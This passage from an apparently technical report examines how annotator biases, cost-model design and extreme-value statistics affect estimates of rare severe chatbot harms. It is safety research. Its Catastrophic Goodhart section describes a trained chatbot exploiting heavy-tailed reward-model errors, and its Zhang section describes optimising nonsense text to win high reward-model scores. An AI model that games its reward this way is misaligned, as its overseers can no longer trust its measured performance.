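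Paired comparisons avoid this problem because almost anyone who sees both fires will mark the larger one as worse. Some criminologists have gone back to using them. *A new approach for ranking crime seriousness* (Francis, Soothill and Dittrich, 2001) uses them to study how judges and magistrates rank offences, and Pina-Sánchez and Gosling (2022) prefer them to direct estimates for measuring how severe sentences are.

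When two harms are stated as numbers, annotators only have to compare the numbers. Almost all of them would agree that $500,000 of damage is worse than $490,000, and the logistic formula would turn that agreement into a very large gap in estimated severity. Weber's law can hold only when people have to judge the size of a harm from a description, as they usually do with chatbot responses.

### Large numbers of victims

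In the national survey, a bomb that killed 20 people scored 72.1 and a bomb that killed one person scored 43.9, so people judged the first only 1.6 times as serious as the second. A bomb that hurt nobody scored 24.5, so part of each score is for the bombing itself. Subtracting 24.5 from each score leaves 47.6 for the 20 deaths and 19.4 for the single death, which is a ratio of 2.5, or a β of 0.30.

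Studies of wars give a similar figure. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports earlier experiments in which the felt size of a war rose with its death toll with a β of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed twice as large. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99 and the compression almost disappeared. A developer therefore can't use β from one questionnaire to correct another.

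Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three experiments of their own on what they call psychophysical numbing. In one, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit as 6.5 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.5 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send it 93% of the time to the small camps and 59% of the time to the large ones. (These averages leave out students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.)

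In another experiment, 165 students stated how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people. Among those students, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the students instead ranked three treatments with their effects shown side by side, most ranked them by the number of lives saved.

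Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the three experiments with 4,799 people in total. The plane experiment replicated twice. The refugee experiment, in which students had compared programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees with unrelated road and employment programmes, failed to replicate in three attempts. In all three, people leaned towards saving lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result.

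So the total number of people at risk affects judgements, but not always in the same direction. For a cost model, this means annotators might judge a plan to poison 500 people differently in a village than in a large city. The experiments held the number of lives saved constant, so they provide less evidence about whether people treat 100,000 deaths as ten times as bad as 10,000.

### Paying to save birds

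The best-known evidence of insensitivity to scale comes from litigation. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon hired researchers to examine contingent valuation, which prices environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups of shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average was 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, which is a β of about 0.02.

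Exxon had an interest in this result, although one of the researchers, Kevin Boyle, later wrote in a foreword that the company did not pressure the team. The survey's design is a more serious problem. Even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the population, so all three numbers would have seemed very small to people who thought in percentages.

*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) describes several mistakes of this kind. Respondents may use a different measure from the researcher's, treat a small programme as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that the programme would work. Carson argues that careful design and pretesting generally avoid the problem, and cites more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different quantities.

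In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed another explanation, that people pay for a warm glow, the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which is much the same for any number of birds. Carson replies that motives don't matter to an economist as long as people really would pay. That may be a fair defence of a survey of what people would pay, but a developer wants to know how much harm occurs, which a warm glow doesn't measure.

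Carson's tests are also weak for this purpose, because they check only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit. In a survey on cleaning up lakes in Ontario, Kahneman had reported that people would pay hardly any more for the whole province than for one small part of it. Carson recalculates the difference as 50% and counts this as evidence of sensitivity. That may be enough for economists, but a harm scale on which a whole province counts for only 1.5 times as much as one small area would hide almost all of the tail.

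A stricter test is whether payments for the parts of a programme add up to the payment for the whole. Economists still disagree about how to run it. Desvousges and two colleagues published such a test in 2015. Whitehead criticised it, they replied, and Whitehead (2024) defends his criticisms against that reply.

### Small probabilities

Most dangerous responses never lead to harm, so an annotator comparing two of them has to weigh both how likely each is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Lotteries state the probability, but people don't take stated probabilities at face value.

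In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to a stated probability p, using choices by 25 graduate students between gambles for money. For losses, the weight was

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

People give a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. If an annotator considers harm A with certainty as bad as a 1% chance of harm B, they therefore regard B as about 25 times as bad as A, not 100 times.

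| Stated chance of B | Weight | Ratio the developer infers | Ratio the annotator means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10 | 6 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 100 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 1,000 | 119 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 10,000 | 577 |

Tversky and Kahneman used no probabilities below 1%, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

The same distortion affects lotteries used to measure k. When the chance of B rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, its weight rises only 4.3-fold. If the true k is 1, the share of annotators who judge the lottery worse than A would rise from 50% to 81% instead of 91%, and the developer would conclude k is about 1.6.

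Overweighting small probabilities makes rare disasters look worse than the annotator thinks they are, while insensitivity to large numbers makes them look less bad than they are. In the 1% example, the two errors would cancel if β, the exponent relating felt badness to harm, were 0.7. With the war study's β of 0.32, B would be more than 20,000 times as harmful as A, so the developer's figure of 100 would be far too low. Correcting only for the overweighted probability would lower it further.

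People who learn probabilities from experience tend to give rare events too little weight rather than too much. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When people read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss. When they learned them by drawing samples, only 28% did. Small samples often miss a rare event, and people also give recent draws more weight.

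Annotators learn about chatbots in much the same way. If one response in 10,000 is severe, an annotator who reads 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of seeing no severe ones. That annotator's impression of how often severe responses occur is very unreliable, and a developer should measure their frequency some other way.

### Failing to recognise danger

In the cases so far, the annotators knew what would happen, but a person reading a technical response may not. A working protocol for growing a pathogen can look as dull as a laboratory manual, and a bomb recipe that would never work can sound terrifying.

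Suppose 30% of annotators realise that a protocol would work and always mark it as worse than a guide to stealing cars. The other 70% see nothing alarming and choose at random. The protocol then wins 65% of comparisons. With a logistic link and k = 1, it appears 1.9 times as harmful as the guide, whether it could kill ten people or ten thousand. If the 70% all consider the guide worse instead, the protocol wins only 30% of comparisons and ranks below it. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not correct the bias.

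Overlooking a danger is a different problem from undervaluing large harms, because it makes annotators rank harms in the wrong order, and no transformation of the scores can repair that. Someone who feels that 100,000 deaths are only twice as bad as 10,000 still ranks them correctly, and anchors can correct the scale.

Indirect evidence suggests that experts are much better than non-experts at recognizing dangerous technical content. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%. The questions test knowledge rather than judgements of harm, but an annotator who can't tell whether a procedure is correct also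 can't tell whether a protocol is dangerous or useless. Experts still got about a third of the questions wrong, so their judgements of harm may be unreliable too.

### Getting better judgements

One remedy is to split the task between experts and ordinary annotators. An expert reads the technical response and describes what it would enable, for instance "a trained chemist could probably make enough of this to kill about 50 people". Ordinary annotators then compare these descriptions, much as people in the crime survey rated offences with stated injuries and losses. The expert's estimate may be wrong, but the developer can check it separately from the annotators' values.

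Training seems to help a little. The β for thefts rose from 0.24 in the national survey's pretest to 0.26 in the first month of the main survey, after better training and clearer instructions, and to 0.28 a few months later. The researchers suspect that the interviewers were getting better at explaining the task. A β of 0.28 is still heavy compression, so training is unlikely to produce proportional answers. Showing the options side by side and giving death tolls in more than one form may help more.

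Consistency checks can expose distorted probabilities. Suppose an annotator regards B as 5 times as bad as A, and C as 25 times as bad as A. Under Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting, the developer would infer that C is 100 times as bad as A from a direct lottery between them, but 58 times as bad from a chain of two lotteries, from A to B and from B to C. Both figures are too high, but the mismatch shows that the annotator isn't taking the probabilities at face value.

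For technical responses, the developer can use questions with known answers to test who can recognise a working procedure. The questions can use procedures from harmless laboratory work, with half altered so that they fail. Someone who can't tell the difference will score about 50%, and 100 questions are enough to measure a person's score to within about 10 percentage points. Only people who score well above 50% should then judge severe technical responses.

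Comparisons with known answers can also test Weber's law. The developer collects descriptions of real accidents, removes the death tolls, and pairs accidents whose tolls differ by a factor of ten, such as about 1 and 10 deaths, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. If 91% of annotators pick the deadlier accident at every level, k is 1 throughout. If agreement falls to 82% for the deadliest pairs, k has risen to 1.5 there, and 200 votes at each level would be enough to detect the change. The accidents have to be obscure, because annotators will remember the death toll of a famous one, but few accidents with thousands of deaths are obscure.

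## How trained cost models treat severe harms

Annotators' misjudgements carry over into any cost model trained on their answers, and the training adds further distortions. The best-documented example is the cost model that Dai and colleagues built for Safe RLHF in 2023. Researchers still use this design. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) follows its training procedure, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) scores harmfulness with a cost model from the same group at Peking University.

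These academic projects on open models show that comparisons remain a standard research tool for modelling harm, but not how far the largest developers rely on them for severe harms. Developers have used other tools as well. Ji and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Meta filtered text with classifiers, which sort it into categories.

### Comparisons plus safety labels

Annotators for Safe RLHF first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the three to six responses to each prompt by harmlessness, which gave 3 to 15 pairs per prompt.

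Suppose annotators mark response A as more harmful than response B, and the cost model gives them scores a and b. Training reduces the loss

loss = −ln σ(a − b) − ln σ(s_A × a) − ln σ(s_B × b),

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The two sign terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

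Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons, each between a real response and a virtual one that lies exactly on the boundary of safety and has a score of zero. An "unsafe" label means that the real response is worse than the virtual one, and a "safe" label means the reverse. The model gives the "unsafe" label a probability of σ(a − 0) = σ(a). Nobody has to write the virtual response, because only its score enters the formula.

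The virtual response is the same for every prompt, so the labels link different prompts and partly make up for the lack of comparisons between them. But the line between safe and unsafe may not represent the same amount of harm in every category. Annotators might draw it at a mild insult in one category and at a vague hint about poisons in another.

The labels provide almost no information about distances above zero, because the reservoir plan and a mild insult both get +1. An "unsafe" label raises a score a with a gradient of size 1 − σ(a), which is 0.12 at a score of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. How far the plan ends up above the insult therefore depends on the comparisons within each prompt and on how the network generalises. The zero point can't be used to determine k either, because that requires two anchors with known harms, and nobody has measured the harm of the virtual response.

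On test data, the cost models ranked 70% to 76% of pairs correctly and gave 85% to 96% of responses a score with the correct sign. Annotators agreed about harmlessness only 67% of the time, so the ranking figure may be near the best that such data allow. Both figures combine severe and mild harms, but a proper test of the tail would have to measure them separately.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push safe responses' scores above zero, into the unsafe range. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators always mark a second safe response as more harmful. With two comparisons for every label, the second response's best-fitting score is +0.1. The ratio comes from a prompt with five responses, which make ten pairs.

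The Safe RLHF loss doesn't work that way, because every comparison includes a label for each of its two responses. Each response therefore has one label for every comparison it appears in, however many responses there are. The best-fitting score in the example is then −0.45, so the response still scores as safe. More generally, losing harmlessness comparisons to responses that score below zero can't raise a safe response above zero, because at a score of zero each label pushes it down with a force of 0.5 and each such comparison pushes it up with less.

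In Pandit and colleagues' second example, the cost model already scores the pair correctly, giving the safe response −0.9 and the unsafe one 2.6. Safe RLHF puts the more harmful response first, which makes the loss 0.44. Pandit and colleagues swapped the two responses, reported a loss of 12.2, and wrongly concluded that training would push the model away from the right answer.

Their other criticism, that the cost model reacts to alarming words, has better support. The model rated as unsafe a response telling a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith, and a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. If such errors are common, the model could rate a lurid but useless threat as more harmful than a dull protocol that works, just as non-expert annotators might.

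As a remedy, Pandit and colleagues propose a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. It may judge individual responses better, but it is worse for studying the tail because every unsafe response has the same target value, so the training data contain no information about severity. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest graded labels as future work.

### An average in place of a limit

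Dai and colleagues originally wanted to make the chatbot as helpful as possible on the condition that no response had a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible response, so they put the condition on the average:

average cost score + d ≤ 0,

where the developer chooses d. During training, a penalty on cost grows while the average is over the limit and shrinks once it is under.

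The average score is a poor guide to rare severe harms. Suppose a chatbot gives 999 refusals that each score −5 and one dangerous response that scores 10. The average score is −4.985. If the dangerous response scored 20 instead, the average score would rise only to −4.975, but if k is 1, the average harm would rise from 22 to about 485,000 times the harm at the boundary of safety.

The discrepancy arises because the score behaves like a logarithm of harm. Expected harm is an arithmetic mean, which a single huge value can dominate, but averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to such values.

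Over three rounds of training, the method reduced the share of the chatbot's responses that annotators considered harmful from 53% to 2.5%. These figures don't measure severity, so the remaining 2.5% could be the mildest of the original harms or the worst.

Pandit and colleagues also constrain the average cost during training. When the chatbot answers a user, however, their method can draw several candidate responses and penalise each one whose cost exceeds the limit. This restores a rule for individual responses. The cost model only has to place each response on the correct side of the limit, not measure how far over it is. The rule does not protect against harms that the cost model fails to detect.

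### Severity labels that stop at "severe"

PKU-SafeRLHF grades harms as minor, moderate, or severe, which adds some of the information about severity that safe-or-unsafe labels lack. Ji and colleagues defined the grades by how many people a harm affects and what recovery requires. People recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to intervene, while severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources.

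Random prompts would have produced few severe responses, so Ji and colleagues gave a language model the severity rules and had it write prompts ranging from minor to severe for each of 19 categories of harm. The dataset therefore has good coverage, but its mix of severities reflects how the prompts were written, not how often a deployed chatbot would cause severe harm.

Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the 265,000 labelled answers. It distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy but was less reliable at classifying severity. For each severity level in the table, precision is the share of the model's labels at that level that were correct, and recall is the share of answers at that level that the model identified.

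| Severity level | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The model missed 36% of the severe responses. It may have labelled many of them moderate rather than safe, which would be good enough for a filter that blocks both moderate and severe responses but would understate their severity in an estimate of the tail.

Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use. The model wrongly labelled 2.65% of non-severe responses as severe, and its precision of 0.71 implies that about 9% of the test set was severe. If only one response in 10,000 were severe, the same error rates would produce about 400 false alarms for every severe response caught.

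The severe level has no upper limit, so counting severe labels can show how often harm crosses the line between moderate and severe, but not how far beyond it the harm goes. This would be true even if the moderation model labeled every case correctly.

The 166,800 comparisons could in principle fill this gap, because annotators can rank two severe responses to the same prompt. But language models with seven or eight billion parameters wrote the responses, so probably few of them contain workable plans for a catastrophe. A cost model trained on these data has to extrapolate to such plans from much weaker ones.

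### Looking for severity inside a reward model

A network may contain information about severity that its score doesn't show. Researchers look for this information by probing. They freeze a trained reward model, feed it prompts and responses, and train a simple classifier to predict a label from the numbers that the final layer produces. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, those numbers contain information about the label.

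Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Preference Representations*, using the severity labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. With the best reward model, the classifier told harmful from harmless responses 90.9% of the time. With three classes (harmless, minor harm and anything worse), its accuracy was 87.3%. A baseline built on the same language model reached 80.4% and 75.6%. With two other reward models, accuracy on the two-class test was only 54.5%, so a reward model doesn't automatically learn to represent harm.

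The three-class test merges the moderate and severe levels, so a reward model could pass it without distinguishing a theft from a massacre. The original labels would allow a test that separates the two levels, though "severe" would still be its highest level. Such a test should also compare responses to the same prompt. Ji and colleagues wrote prompts for particular levels, so a classifier might do well by recognising the prompt's topic, regardless of what the response adds.

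Even if a probe succeeds, the score may not reflect severity. The score is a single weighted sum of the numbers in the final layer, and the weights may be at or near zero for the numbers that encode severity. If so, that would be fairly good news for a developer, who could keep the network and fit new weights to items with known harms.

Huo and colleagues also used the final layer to decide which rewards to trust. They grouped familiar examples into clusters and discarded training responses that were far from every cluster. The resulting chatbot beat a reference model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% when they kept all the responses. With a cost model, the same rule could discard the most extreme harms, because they are the least similar to the data. Sending those responses to a human expert would be better.

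### Light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed harm

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models directly to learn when training a chatbot on an imperfect reward backfires. They model the reward as the sum of a response's true utility and an error. Developers usually penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. They hope that a chatbot that stays close to the original can't exploit the errors much.

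Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/(4x²), the power law from the first table in this report. In the original model, only one response in four million has an error above 1,000. Raising that share to one in 1,000 increases the average reward by at least 1 but adds only about 0.007 to the KL divergence. Taking one response in a million from the region where the error exceeds a million also raises the average by at least 1, and adds only 0.000014.

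With exponential errors, either change would add about 1. Such extreme responses are so improbable in the original model that making them even slightly common incurs a large penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can shrink towards zero while the average reward grows without limit, and the true utility needn't improve at all. Relaxing the penalty makes the chatbot's true utility grow without limit if errors and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that errors and utility probably aren't independent in practice.

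To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences that a chatbot had generated. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's on the chatbot's text. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for high-scoring sequences and found none that scored high enough to justify the KL divergence needed to produce it.

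These results are mildly reassuring about training, but they don't rule out that a cost model underestimates the tail. Both networks were general reward models, not cost models, and a sample of 16,000 contains, on average, fewer than two responses beyond the 1-in-10,000 level. The more serious problem is that harm can be heavy-tailed even when the scores are light-tailed.

Suppose a cost model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and harm is proportional to exp(k × score). The histogram of scores is the same in every row of the table.

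| k | 1-in-10,000 harm, as a multiple of the median | Share of all harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,700 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 70,000 | 75% |

Harm is lognormal in all three rows, so its tail index ξ is zero. Kwa and colleagues still call a lognormal distribution heavy-tailed, because they use the term for any tail that falls more slowly than every exponential.

Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed rewards as a strong sign of light-tailed errors. They mention one exception, which they don't expect in practice, where utility and error are both heavy-tailed but cancel out. For a cost model, this exception could easily be the normal case. If the score tracks the logarithm of harm, then the error (score minus harm) falls almost as fast as harm rises. The score stays light-tailed, and the model may still rank every response correctly.

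More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that scores from common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts the models were trained for. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which doesn't change the ranking of responses. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561.

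They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot on the transformed rewards and scored its responses with a stronger reward model. Under the usual KL penalty, these scores rose at first and then collapsed, while the reward used for training generally kept rising. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which discourages large increases in the probability of individual responses more strongly, prevented the collapse. Two reward scales with identical rankings can therefore produce very different chatbots, so a developer's choice of scale for a cost model also affects how training goes.

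Zhang and colleagues also attacked a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by training a language model to find token sequences that the reward model would score highly, even if the text was nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. The shape of the tail therefore depends on who or what writes the responses. Gibberish can also get an extreme score, so heavy-tailed cost scores would not prove that harm is heavy-tailed.

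### Training on the tail of the score

If an average hides rare harms, a natural remedy is to train on the worst scores. Chittepu and colleagues call their version of this RAD. It starts from first-order stochastic dominance over the original chatbot, which would hold on any increasing transformation of the cost scale but is too strict to use directly in training. RAD replaces it with a requirement on quantiles:

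average over q of max(0, Q_original(q) − Q_trained(q)) ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost score that a share q of responses don't exceed. In words, the quantiles that improved must have improved by enough in total.

The average can give more weight to the worst quantiles. This connects it to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles where worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, while CVaR puts all the weight on the worst outcomes (the worst 10% in RAD's experiments).

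Chittepu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with seven weightings of RAD, three times each. Their cost model classified 55% of the original model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for the CVaR version of RAD. Four other versions scored between 94% and 96%. The remaining two scored 92% and 88%, below Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer. The same cost model had guided the training, so these figures can't reveal harms that it misses.

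The CVaR version did less well in an outside test, in which GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Both figures varied by around seven points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A version that put less emphasis on the tail did better, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%, and its results varied much less.

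A chatbot can satisfy RAD's requirement even if its most extreme responses get worse, because the requirement ignores quantiles that worsened. Suppose that κ is 10, as in the experiments, and all the weight is on the worst 10% of responses. If 99% of those quantiles improve by 10.2 points and the last 1% worsen by 50, RAD counts the last 1% as zero and the average improvement is 10.1, which exceeds κ. Chittepu and colleagues include a term for this in their guarantee and say that it typically approaches zero by the end of training.

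The value of κ also depends on the scale of the score. Doubling all the scores would turn an improvement of 5 into an improvement of 10 without changing any response. A point also represents more harm at high scores than at low ones. If k is 1, a fall from 10 to 9 prevents about 22,000 times as much harm as a fall from 0 to −1. Spectral weights can't correct for this because they depend on a response's rank, not its score. One of RAD's weightings rises exponentially, but it counts the worst response only 20 times as heavily as the best.

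Horwitz and colleagues apply similar ideas to preference games, in which a chatbot's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response to an opponent's. Standard training maximises the average payoff, but they replace the average with CVaR or with entropic risk, which takes exponentials before averaging so that bad outcomes count for more.

The evaluation used prompts with the highest severity grade from PKU-SafeRLHF. A response won if a judge preferred it and the cost model scored it as safer. On the hardest eighth of 100 prompts, the entropic version won 60.9% of the time, the better of two CVaR versions 56.8% and ordinary training 57.2%. The uncertainty on each figure is about five points, so none of the differences is clear. On randomly chosen prompts, the gains were larger, from 27.1% to 37.1% for the entropic version, but so was the uncertainty.

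In these games, the method controls the risk of losing comparisons, not the risk of severe harm. The payoff lies between 0 and 1. A response that loses to a refusal 99% of the time and one that loses 99.99% of the time differ in payoff by only about 0.01, however many people the second could hurt. The evaluation has the same limit, because it counts a response as safer whether the margin is small or large.

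Would training on the tail help if the cost model compresses severe harms? Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 responses, and consider the worst 100 from each, which CVaR averages in RAD. Let k be 1, and measure harm in multiples of the harm at a score of zero. All 100 of chatbot A's responses have a true log harm of 4. For chatbot B, 99 have a true log harm of 3 and one has a true log harm of 15, but the cost model scores that one at 10 because its training data contained nothing so severe.

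| What CVaR averages | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| The cost model's scores | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Correct scores | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| exp(the cost model's scores) | 55 | 240 |
| True harm | 55 | 32,700 |

CVaR calculated from the scores favours chatbot B, although its true CVaR is about 600 times the other chatbot's. Correcting the compressed score makes almost no difference, because averaging logarithms gives the extreme response little weight. Converting each score into harm before averaging leads to the right choice even with the compressed score, but understates chatbot B's CVaR by a factor of 136. If the cost model had failed to detect the danger and given the response a score of 5, this method would give chatbot B a CVaR of 21 and also pick the wrong chatbot.

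Training on the tail can therefore help with severe harms that the cost model recognises, provided that the developer converts scores into harm first. Entropic risk does this automatically when a developer applies it to cost scores instead of win probabilities. Its formula is

entropic risk = (1/k) × ln(average of exp(k × score)),

which is the logarithm of average harm divided by k, up to a constant. The developer still needs a good value of k from anchors.

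Converted scores are heavy-tailed, but a penalty on harm can't raise the reward above zero. The scores therefore fall outside the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which describes a failure that can occur when rewards have a heavy upper tail. The practical difficulty is that severe harms seldom appear during training, and when one does, it can outweigh everything else in its batch. A developer could add severe responses to the batches, but would then have to correct for how rare they really are.

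## Fitting the tail above a threshold

A test run of 30,000 responses contains about three responses beyond the 1-in-10,000 level and has a 97% chance of containing none beyond the 1-in-1,000,000 level. To estimate how highly a cost model would score those rarer responses, a developer has to extrapolate. The standard method, peaks-over-threshold, is to pick a high threshold, fit a curve to only the scores above it, and extend the curve beyond the data.

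### The generalized Pareto distribution

The method rests on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published one version in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), on how much longer something lasts once it has already lasted a long time, and James Pickands independently published another in 1975. For scores, the matching question is how far a score goes past a threshold once it has passed it. Under a mild condition, as the threshold rises towards the top of the distribution, the exceedances come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

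P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here x is the amount by which an output exceeds the threshold, ξ is the tail index, and σ sets the scale of the exceedances. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

The condition applies to the levels exceeded by one output in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and so on. Far enough into the tail, each step between levels must be a fixed multiple, 10^ξ, of the previous step. ξ is zero if the steps are equal and 0.5 if each step is about 3.2 times the previous one.

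Almost every textbook distribution meets this condition. Wadsworth and colleagues give P(Y > y) = 1/ln(y) as the best-known exception. Harm has a tail like this if annotators' noise is Cauchy and harm grows exponentially with score, as in the earlier Cauchy link example. Peaks-over-threshold would then fail on harm but still work on the scores.

The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) discusses the normal distribution, whose tail index ξ is zero in the limit. Convergence is so slow that fits to actual samples give a negative ξ. The paper's formula for the best ξ near a given level gives −0.13 at the 1-in-100 level of a normal distribution and −0.06 at the 1-in-10,000 level.

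The reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined often looked roughly normal, so a developer may well encounter this case. For a normal distribution, extrapolating from the 1-in-100 level with ξ at −0.13 puts the 1-in-1,000,000 score about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the correct 4.75. It also implies that scores can't exceed 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, although a normal distribution has no maximum. If the standard deviation is 2 and k is 1, the extrapolation understates the 1-in-1,000,000 harm by a factor of 2.2.

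### From a fit to a 1-in-1,000,000 level

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's outputs exceed the threshold. The level that a share p of all outputs exceeds is then higher than the threshold by

(σ/ξ) × [(0.01/p)^ξ − 1],

or σ × ln(0.01/p) if ξ is zero. For the 1-in-1,000,000 level, 0.01/p is 10,000. With σ = 1, the level is ln(10,000) = 9.2 above the threshold if ξ is zero, and 2 × (100 − 1) = 198 above it if ξ is 0.5. The table gives other values, all as distances above the threshold.

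| ξ | 1-in-10,000 level | 1-in-1,000,000 level | CVaR at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 26.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | 398 |
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | Infinite |

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same approach to estimate CVaR during a system's training, and notes that CVaR is finite only if ξ is below 1.

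Statisticians usually estimate σ and ξ by maximum likelihood. For any trial pair of values, the formula gives the probability density of each observed exceedance, and a computer searches for the pair that makes the product of these densities largest. With n independent exceedances, the standard error of ξ is roughly

SE = (1 + ξ) / √n,

as long as ξ is above −0.5 and the sample is large. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is 300 exceedances. If the estimate of ξ is zero, its standard error is 0.058, and the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.11. Even if σ were known to be exactly 1, the 1-in-1,000,000 level could be anywhere from 5.7 to 16.2 above the threshold. If k is 1, the harms at those two scores differ by a factor of about 36,000.

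The fitting software can also introduce errors. In *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) ran several packages on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 20 exceedances each. Some packages returned values of ξ below −1, where the likelihood has no maximum. Two returned suspiciously many estimates of exactly zero, and another gave estimates that were biased upwards because it tended to crash when ξ was negative. A developer can catch many of these errors by fitting the same data with two packages.

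### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives the developer plenty of exceedances, but many of them are ordinary outputs that provide little information about the extremes. A high threshold leaves too few to fit. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none that was best for every distribution. When they simulated data to estimate a 1-in-1,000 level, the threshold that gave the most accurate estimate usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles. They conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because the body of a distribution merges gradually into its tail.

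Harm may not increase so gradually across chatbot outputs. The top 5% of scores might consist almost entirely of swearing, with a handful of workable plans for serious crimes at the very top. If 1,490 of 1,500 exceedances were swearing, the fit would describe how swearing gets worse. A developer should read a sample of the exceedances before fitting anything.

Stability plots use a convenient property of the generalized Pareto distribution. If it holds above a threshold u, it also holds above every higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of

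σ_v = σ_u + ξ(v − u).

The developer refits the model at a series of rising thresholds, plots each estimate of ξ with its interval, and looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the estimates stay level. A second plot shows the average exceedance at each threshold. Where the model holds, this plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for an exponential tail (ξ = 0) and has a slope of 1 when ξ is 0.5.

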